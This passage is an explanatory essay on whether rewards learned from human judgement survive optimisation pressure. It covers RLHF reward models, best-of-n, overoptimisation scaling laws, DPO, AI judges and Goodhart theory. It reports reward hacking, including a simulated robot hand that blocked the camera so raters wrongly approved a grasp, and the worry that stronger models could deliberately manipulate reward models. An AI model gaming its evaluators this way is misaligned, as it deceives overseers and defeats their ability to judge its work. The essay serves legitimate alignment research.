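# Can rewards based on human approval or human judgement withstand optimisation pressure?

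## What is a reward built from human judgement, and what would make it robust?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it collects more of some numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can simply be the score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for how helpful an answer is or how well an egg has been scrambled, so designers show people two attempts, ask which is better, and build the reward from their replies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this idea up to deep neural networks. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's ChatGPT later made the method famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human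 Feedback* (2025) treats it as one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training on internet text.

A reward built from human judgement is an estimate of what people want. Training pushes the system towards whatever the estimate scores highly, which is a concern because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI safety researchers disagree about how bad the damage gets and whether anything prevents it when the system in training is very capable.

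### From two answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a real case from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

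That mark is the only raw material, and it records which of the two was better without a score or a reason. Designers use comparisons because people find them easier than the alternatives. Writing an ideal answer from scratch is slow, and Christiano's team found that raters gave consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent absolute scores. People can also compare clips of a robot or, in proposals for approval-directed agents (which would take whichever action an overseer would rate highest after thinking it over), single actions.

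A reward model turns many such marks into a number for any answer, including answers that no one has rated. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one score. Designers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(rater prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

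The same idea is used in chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that a rater picks Ramaphosa is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If the rater picked Ramaphosa, the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, that probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average loss over the whole dataset.

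Scores of 102 and 101 would have worked equally well, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A score of 2 therefore means only that the answer is better than one scored 1 for the same question. The comparisons don't show how good an answer must be to be acceptable.

Next comes the policy, the model that the designers want to improve, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. They train it to maximise

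average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy).

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. It is zero when the distribution hasn't changed, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. τ sets how heavily training penalises this movement. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to drift can exploit its weaknesses without improving.

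The best possible policy for this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward / τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose our two answers are the only ones, and the starting policy says Zuma 80% of the time. At τ = 1, Ramaphosa's one-point lead multiplies the odds of that answer by 2.7, which raises its probability from 20% to about 40%. At τ = 0.25 the multiplier is 55 and the probability reaches 93%. At τ = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, and the probability of Zuma is close to zero. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and if the one-point lead were a mistake, the policy would amplify the mistake by just as much.

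### Two ways of applying pressure

A proxy reward is the score that a process optimises in place of the quality the score is supposed to track. Optimisation pressure is how hard the process selects or trains outputs for a high proxy reward. There are two common ways to apply this pressure.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each round starts from the updated policy, so over many rounds the policy can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never have generated.

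Best-of-n changes nothing in the weights. It draws n answers from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that related techniques often sit behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computing on each query. The policy never moves, but the answers that come out still follow a new distribution, and its distance from the old one has a neat formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use to measure pressure:

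KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If no two answers tie, we can derive the formula by ranking all the answers the policy might give by score, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws then lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over those best draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

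With n = 1 there is no selection and the KL is zero. Ten samples give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples per question, which gives 10. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n stays close to the original model. In their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, by contrast, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and it reached much higher values than in best-of-n for a similar improvement. KL is therefore a reasonable measure of optimisation pressure within one method, but a poor one for comparing the two.

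### When the judge is not a person

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert writes that the data required budgets of between $100,000 and $1 million, which open research groups could not afford. So developers began using language models as judges. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts replies, criticises them against written principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revisions. An AI evaluator then picks the better of two replies, and its choices replace human labels. Liu and colleagues report results suggesting that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but they warn that any bias or overconfidence in the AI judge becomes part of the training objective. A rubric narrows the AI judge's job further by listing what a good answer to one prompt must contain, and the judge marks each answer against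 that list. Lambert therefore classes rubrics as AI feedback.

For some tasks, developers can do without human judgement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the code that the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This approach drove the recent progress in reasoning models, but it only works when a program can check the output. Lambert prints two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No program can establish which is better, and readers will disagree. Even where a program can check the output, it measures only a small part of quality. Code can pass every test and still be very hard to maintain. Helpfulness, safety and tone have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge them.

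### Two gaps

Between the number that a policy maximises and the thing that people want, two separate things can go wrong.

The first is the modelling gap, between the reward model and the raters' labels. The reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons and has to generalise to all other outputs. Its predictions may be excellent on answers like those in the dataset, but optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including some outputs that the reward model overrates. As the policy changes, its outputs also drift away from the ones that people rated. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the outputs that the optimised policy produces.

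In one experiment with the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, when the agent played badly, and then left it fixed. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, and they repeated the same volley endlessly. The labels came from a program that read the game's true reward, so human error did not cause the failure. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improved.

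The judgement gap is the difference between the labels and what people actually want. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects while raters watched through a camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the raters approved. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by means that the designers did not want. It could have happened even with a reward model that reproduced the raters' verdicts perfectly, and more labels from the same camera would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

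Random rating errors are less serious than systematic ones because they average out over enough labels. Christiano's team allowed for them by assuming, when fitting the reward model, that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The camera trick, however, fooled raters in the same direction every time. The presidential question could go wrong in the same way, because a rater who had last followed South African news in 2017 would have sincerely and consistently marked the Zuma answer as better. People may also want different things. PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, and fitting a single reward model to all of them means combining their conflicting preferences somehow.

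This distinction affects how experiments should be interpreted. Because human labels are expensive, Gao's team replaced the people with a large reward model, treated its score as the true reward (the "gold reward"), and trained smaller reward models on its labels. This set-up measures the modelling gap precisely, but it cannot measure the judgement gap because the gold reward is correct by definition.

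### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law describes an outcome without specifying what causes it. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, any of which can operate across either gap.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is quality plus noise, so picking the top score partly picks noise | The best exam result out of a thousand usually belongs to someone who was good and also lucky |
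| Extremal | Score and quality go together in the ordinary range and part company outside it | Fuller answers please raters, until a policy writes answers far longer than any they have seen |
| Causal | Score and quality are correlated, but raising the score does not raise quality | Careful writers cite sources; adding citations to a careless answer does not make it accurate |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim learns what the measure is and games it | A seller buys five-star reviews for a bad product |

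The Pong agent looks like an extremal case, because it played in situations that the early comparisons had not covered. The robot hand fits the causal row best, because a real grasp produces a certain picture and the hand learned to produce that picture without grasping.

The regressional kind is the gentlest, and Gao's team work out how gentle. Let the proxy be true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Then the expected gain in true quality is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

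variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points better, and one that scores 6 above is really 3 better. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but under those assumptions true quality never falls as the proxy score rises. In their experiments the gold reward did fall while the proxy kept rising (the stage called over-optimisation), so either the noise did not fit the assumptions or another of the four kinds was at work.

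### What "robust" could mean

People who argue about whether these rewards can be made robust are often arguing about different properties. Picture a graph with optimisation pressure along the bottom and true quality, meaning what people want and not what the reward model scores, up the side. At least three claims are possible about the curve:

1. Quality keeps rising as pressure rises. Pure regressional error of the kind just described would allow this.
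2. Quality levels off and does not fall. Past some point extra optimisation is wasted, but it does no harm.
3. Quality stays acceptable under any pressure. It may drop from its peak, but never below some floor, however strong the optimiser.

The third is weaker than the other two in that it permits a decline they rule out, but it is hard to establish because it covers "any" pressure. An experiment tests only a limited range, such as up to 10 nats in Gao's largest best-of-n run, and a curve still rising at the end of that range doesn't show what happens beyond it. A claim about any pressure has to cover optimisers that no one has built, so it needs an argument as well as measurements.

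It also needs a minimum acceptable quality, which pairwise comparisons don't provide because they determine only the differences between scores. Someone has to decide separately what counts as acceptable and whether the minimum applies to the average answer or the worst one. The average is enough for a poem, but if an agent can move money or delete files, a good average can hide a single harmful action. Setting τ so high that the policy never leaves its starting point would also satisfy the third claim, but it would make the training pointless by leaving quality unchanged. A robustness claim is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much the training improved the policy.

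## How far can a learned reward model be optimised before real quality falls?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, and it mostly worked. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) wrote summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

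The team then tested how far they could optimise against the reward model before it stopped being useful. Using an earlier version of it, they trained a series of policies with different KL penalties and asked the labellers to compare each policy's output with the human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' preference for them fell short of what the reward model predicted and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' choices, so a higher score tended to mean a worse summary. One policy in the series had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two policies the team finally chose.

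The labellers could see that the over-optimised summaries were bad, so the failure lay in how well the reward model matched their judgement. One known weakness was its handling of length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger of the two final reward models scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Still, the learned reward model withstood more optimisation than ROUGE, an older standard metric that automatically scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. When the team used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with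 human feedback.

### A model in place of the labellers

Measuring how real quality changes as a policy is optimised requires a new batch of human judgements at every point, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used this model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

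One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives the answers that a small proxy with 12 million parameters picked from larger and larger batches.

| Samples | Answer with the top proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

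With ten samples, the proxy selected the right answer, but with a hundred it selected an answer involving a tornado instead. The gold score fluctuates because this is a single question. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, so they show typical quality but little about the worst answer.

### The two laws

Gao's team wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to it. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Two formulas then fitted the gold score:

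best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

In both, a sets how fast quality improves at first and b how quickly the improvement wears off. Both have to be estimated from data, separately for each method. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n law gives these figures:

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
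| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Real quality peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2.5 here, or about 1,400 samples per question. With these numbers, best-of-n is fairly hard to over-optimise. Ten samples give 72% of the best possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only about 7% of it. It would take about 200 billion samples per question, far more than anyone would draw in practice, to reach twice the peak distance, where the whole gain is gone.

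Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence (d²) of 7.4 nats and the gain is gone at 55. The margin is narrower in training steps, because in Gao's runs without a penalty d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the curve and this growth rate both held, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would have lost all its gain by about step 2,700.

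The best-of-n law passed a fairly demanding test. The team chose its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and the gold score still followed the formula when they ran n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law has weaker support, because the team tried several forms and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best. That form also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

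Neither law can be right for extreme amounts of optimisation. Both formulas fall without limit as d grows, but if answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and best-of-n with enough samples will always return the one the proxy scores highest. More optimisation then leaves the gold score unchanged. How low that score is depends on the proxy and can't be determined from a curve fitted up to 10 nats.

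### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. In the best-of-n runs, both a and b changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, and only b shrank as the proxy grew. A bigger reward model therefore gives about the same improvement at first, but the improvement continues for longer. In the example above, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the best gold gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

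Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Above the 2,000 threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though a and b did not vary as regularly with the amount of data as they did with model size.

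Policy size made surprisingly little difference when Gao's team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is reassuring, because a stronger policy might have found the reward model's mistakes sooner, but the comparison covers only two policies, both small by today's standards. A KL penalty didn't help, since in their runs it worked much like stopping early.

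### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Perhaps the trouble comes from having a separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without one. It turns around the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that any policy implies a reward:

implied reward = τ × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for each question.

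The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same question. Developers can therefore put the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the human comparisons, treating the policy as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven settings of τ, which controls how strongly the policy is held near its starting point. As a proxy for true quality, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Policies that were free to move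 far often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

Gao's reinforcement learning law also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in real quality therefore looks more dependable than the exact formula for it.

DPO has no separate reward model, but a policy trained with it can still over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons constrain only the answers that appear in them. Suppose there are three possible answers and two conflicting labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy keeps the first two answers equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them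 1% and puts the other 98% on the third answer, which no one has rated.

Model size had a strong effect. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in the range tested. This is consistent with Gao's finding about policy size, because in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so making it bigger improves the reward model too.

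### What more data can do

More comparisons helped, but Gao's team had no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Picture a large pool of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given question makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. People compare M pairs of answers. A policy that knows the results then picks an answer, but it may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality. Its average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

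σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

There are two ceilings in this formula, and the lower one applies. One comes from the KL budget. In a normal distribution, the answers that lie s or more standard deviations above average make up a share of very roughly exp(−s²/2). A policy that picks only from that share has moved about s²/2 nats, so K nats take it about √(2K) standard deviations up. The proof is short. A standard inequality gives, for any positive t,

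gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the question. The policy has no information about any other answer, so picking one gives an average result. Even a flawless reading of the labels can do no better than find the best of the 2pM, and the best of N normal draws lies on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for the case where an average answer is the best on offer.)

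The logarithm makes data a weak lever. Let σ = 1 and p = 0.1:

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain, in standard deviations | KL at which the data ceiling takes over (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 |

The first tenfold increase in data raises the ceiling by 14% and the next by 11%. Doubling the ceiling from 3.90 would take about 80 trillion comparisons. Each tenfold increase also justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. The summarisation study showed a hint of these diminishing returns, as each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

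The formula limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't imply that quality must fall once the policy goes past the useful budget. Aouad and colleagues construct an example to show that the limit is nearly attainable, and quality doesn't fall in it because the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's quality given the comparisons. For such a proxy, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward whatever the policy does. Reward models trained in practice are less well calibrated, and this miscalibration causes over-optimisation.

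The team tested the formula on newer models. The gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the team drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, which takes best-of-n to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

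That peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and the team's statistical test couldn't distinguish it from √(log M) at that size. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, the test favoured √(log M). Randomly flipping a third of the labels worsened the fit only slightly. The evidence that the peak grows very slowly is therefore strong, though the evidence for √(log M) over other slow curves is more modest.

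Because the fits use only the highest point of each run, they also don't measure how steeply quality drops afterwards. Gao's laws remain the better guide to that drop. Aouad's team selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, which applies gentler pressure than training a policy by reinforcement learning. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

### Judges that write their verdicts

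Many current systems use a generative reward model, a language model that acts as a judge by reading two answers and writing which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies on the verdicts of such judges. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories served as the gold standard for quality. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and others gave a verdict straight away.

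The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the quick judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Quality, measured by the gold judge's Elo ratings, fell from its peak by an average of 60 points under the quick judges and 130 under the reasoning judges.

Choosing a judge by its accuracy can be misleading, because in one pair of runs the more accurate judge eventually produced the worse writer. A trained reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold labels about 83% of the time, compared with about 60% for the same model before that training. The policy that learned from the trained judge rose to 803 points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge scored 542.

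Policy size also mattered, with larger policies peaking earlier. Under a reasoning judge of fixed size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. Gao's team had expected this pattern but didn't find it. The two results aren't quite comparable, since Gao's team measured distance in KL, while Raychev and colleagues count training steps and don't claim a law in KL. I would still put less weight on Gao's two-policy comparison than its place in the literature suggests.

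Larger judges gave better results, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the largest quick judge, which had 14 billion parameters, gave the best result.

### How far to trust the gold score

All of these measurements after 2020 use a model in place of people, and that model has its own faults. In the riddle about holes and water, Gao's gold model scored the pothole (0.55) above the sponge (0.48). It therefore rated the answer chosen from 30,000 samples above the one chosen from ten, whereas most people would prefer the sponge.

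A less visible problem is that the gold model and the proxies tend to be closely related. Gao's team built all of theirs on GPT-3 and trained the proxies on the gold model's labels. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same kind of answer, a policy can exploit the shared error while the gold score keeps rising. The real decline in quality may therefore be larger than the measured one. Gao's team list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not carry over to human raters.

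Raychev's team ran into the same difficulty. Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model that gave its verdict immediately, as did the proxies that came out ahead. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained under the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to settle which were better. The team also found that, in one setting, 94% of the outputs at the quick judge's peak opened with the same line. A judge that reads two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others begin identically, so the gold rating could stay high while the policy lost nearly all its variety.

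The summarisation study avoids this problem because people did the judging, and its curve shows that human-judged quality does fall when a reward model is optimised too far. But the study covers only one task and one version of a reward model, and its labellers could check a short summary against a short post. The curve doesn't show where quality would peak for a legal brief or a large piece of software, where raters may not notice the decline.

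The curves may also not extend to stronger systems. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, training or selection produced outputs that exploited the proxy's mistakes, although no policy deliberately looked for them. The team say that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that are. They add that the change might be abrupt, in which case smooth curves fitted to weaker models would not predict it.

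## What does theory say about a fixed judge and an ever stronger optimiser?

The best-of-n measurements stop at about 10 nats, and the policies in these experiments had at most a few billion parameters. To study a fixed judge under a far stronger optimiser, researchers have to prove results about simplified mathematical models. These models differ in what they assume is wrong with the judge. Depending on the fault, the extra optimisation is either merely wasted or does severe harm.

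### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company has three possible projects, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the company will pick the project with the highest one, and the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85. On average, the chosen project will therefore fall short of its estimate by 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and suggested that it may be one reason decision makers distrust the analyses they receive. The effect weakens as the true values of the options move further apart. Their 2007 correction replaced the simulated figures for this weakening but kept the pattern.

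Now suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers, and each score is the sum of the answer's quality and the judge's error. If quality and error are independent and both standard normal, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the top score averages about 4.6. Because quality and error have equal variances, only half of that is expected to be quality, about 2.3, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

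With ten answers the figure is 1.1, and with a million it is 3.4. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means halving every score. That removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so the same answer is still chosen.

Ordinary noise never makes quality fall as selection increases, but noise that is larger on some answers can. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is so unlike the training data that the judge's error on it has a standard deviation of 10. A batch of 1,000 rarely contains such an answer, and the winner's expected quality stays at about 2.2. A batch of a million contains about a hundred, and their highest score averages 25, far above any normal answer. Only 1/101 of the variance in their scores comes from quality, so the winner's expected quality falls to 0.25. Heavy-tailed errors can have the same effect. But expected quality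 doesn't drop below that of an average answer, because errors that are independent of quality can't make bad answers more likely to win than average ones.

### Features that the judge leaves out

Optimisation can leave the result worse than the starting point only if the judge's error is related to quality. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a common error of this kind, in which the proxy measures only some of the things people care about. In their model, people value several attributes but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

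One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being.

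| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises utility at first because the system begins with too little revenue and engagement. Utility peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting value. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy but lowers utility by almost 1.9. The optimiser still takes that step because its objective leaves out diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum.

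The damage in the table stops at 14.1 because the ignored attributes can't fall below zero. The main theorem covers worlds where they can fall much lower. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. Under that assumption, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below any given level, if some ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any fixed proxy that omits an attribute and for any algorithm that fully optimises it.

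Rewards learned from human approval seldom ignore anything completely, since raters react a little to most of what they see, and even small weights affect the outcome. If the proxy in the example gave diversity and well-being a tenth of their true weight, utility would end at 15.5, below the initial 16. At a fifth, it would end at 16.6, a small improvement. The theorem applies most directly to things raters can't see at all, such as depth in the picture of the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object.

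Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. If the system leaves every ignored attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard to enforce for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one based on whatever matters most at the time. This improves utility as long as the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

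### Wrong weights on the right features

Optimising a proxy that includes everything that matters can still lower the true reward if the proxy's weights are wrong. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, with the rewards as weights. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in the direction in which average reward rises fastest.

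Inside the solid, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and the move that raises the proxy may lower the true reward. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the best policy for the proxy and the best policy for the true reward diverge at this point.

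In a two-dimensional version, let accuracy be the true reward and accuracy plus polish be the proxy. Polish takes time, so accuracy can be at most 3 minus half the polish, and polish can't exceed 4. A policy that starts at zero on both and follows the proxy gains accuracy and polish equally until it has 2 of each. It has then run out of time, but it can still raise the proxy from 4 to 5 by giving up one unit of accuracy for two of polish. It ends with an accuracy of 1, which is higher than at the start but half its peak.

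Suppose instead that gaining one unit of polish means losing two units of accuracy. The policy then reaches the limit at accuracy 1 and polish 1. It can then raise the proxy further by trading polish for accuracy, and it ends with accuracy 3, the highest possible. Both cases have the same proxy and the same true reward, so whether optimising the proxy does harm depends on the possible trade-offs, which the designer may not know when choosing the proxy.

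### Why "hackable" does not mean harmful

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy hackable if it scores some policy above another that is better by the true reward. They show that, over the set of all policies, a proxy that isn't hackable must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where one of the two rewards scores all policies the same.

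The result is so strict because policies can mix answers in any proportion. Suppose a question has three possible answers, worth 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1.1 and 2. The proxy ranks them correctly. But a policy that gives the best answer 52% of the time and the worst 48% of the time has a true value of 1.04, which is better than the 1 from always giving the middle answer. The proxy scores the mixture at 1.04 and the middle answer at 1.1, so it ranks the two policies the wrong way round. The proxy is therefore hackable, and it would remain so unless it scored the middle answer exactly halfway between the others.

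Even so, optimising this proxy fully produces a policy that always gives the best answer. Hackability means only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies differently, and the optimiser may never choose between those two. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same objection, that a hackable proxy may still lead to a beneficial policy. An argument that optimisation causes harm has to be about the policy the optimiser arrives at.

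### How much a safe proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) earlier tried to give such an argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Their model has four steps.

1. The designer has preferences over outcomes. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, and its true reward is a number between −1 and 1.
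2. The designer conveys some information about these preferences, for instance through comparisons, written principles or code. The agent builds a proxy reward from it. At this point the proxy contains nothing about what the environment makes possible, beyond what the preferences themselves reveal.
3. The agent learns exactly how the environment works.
4. The agent picks, out of all possible policies, the one with the highest expected proxy reward.

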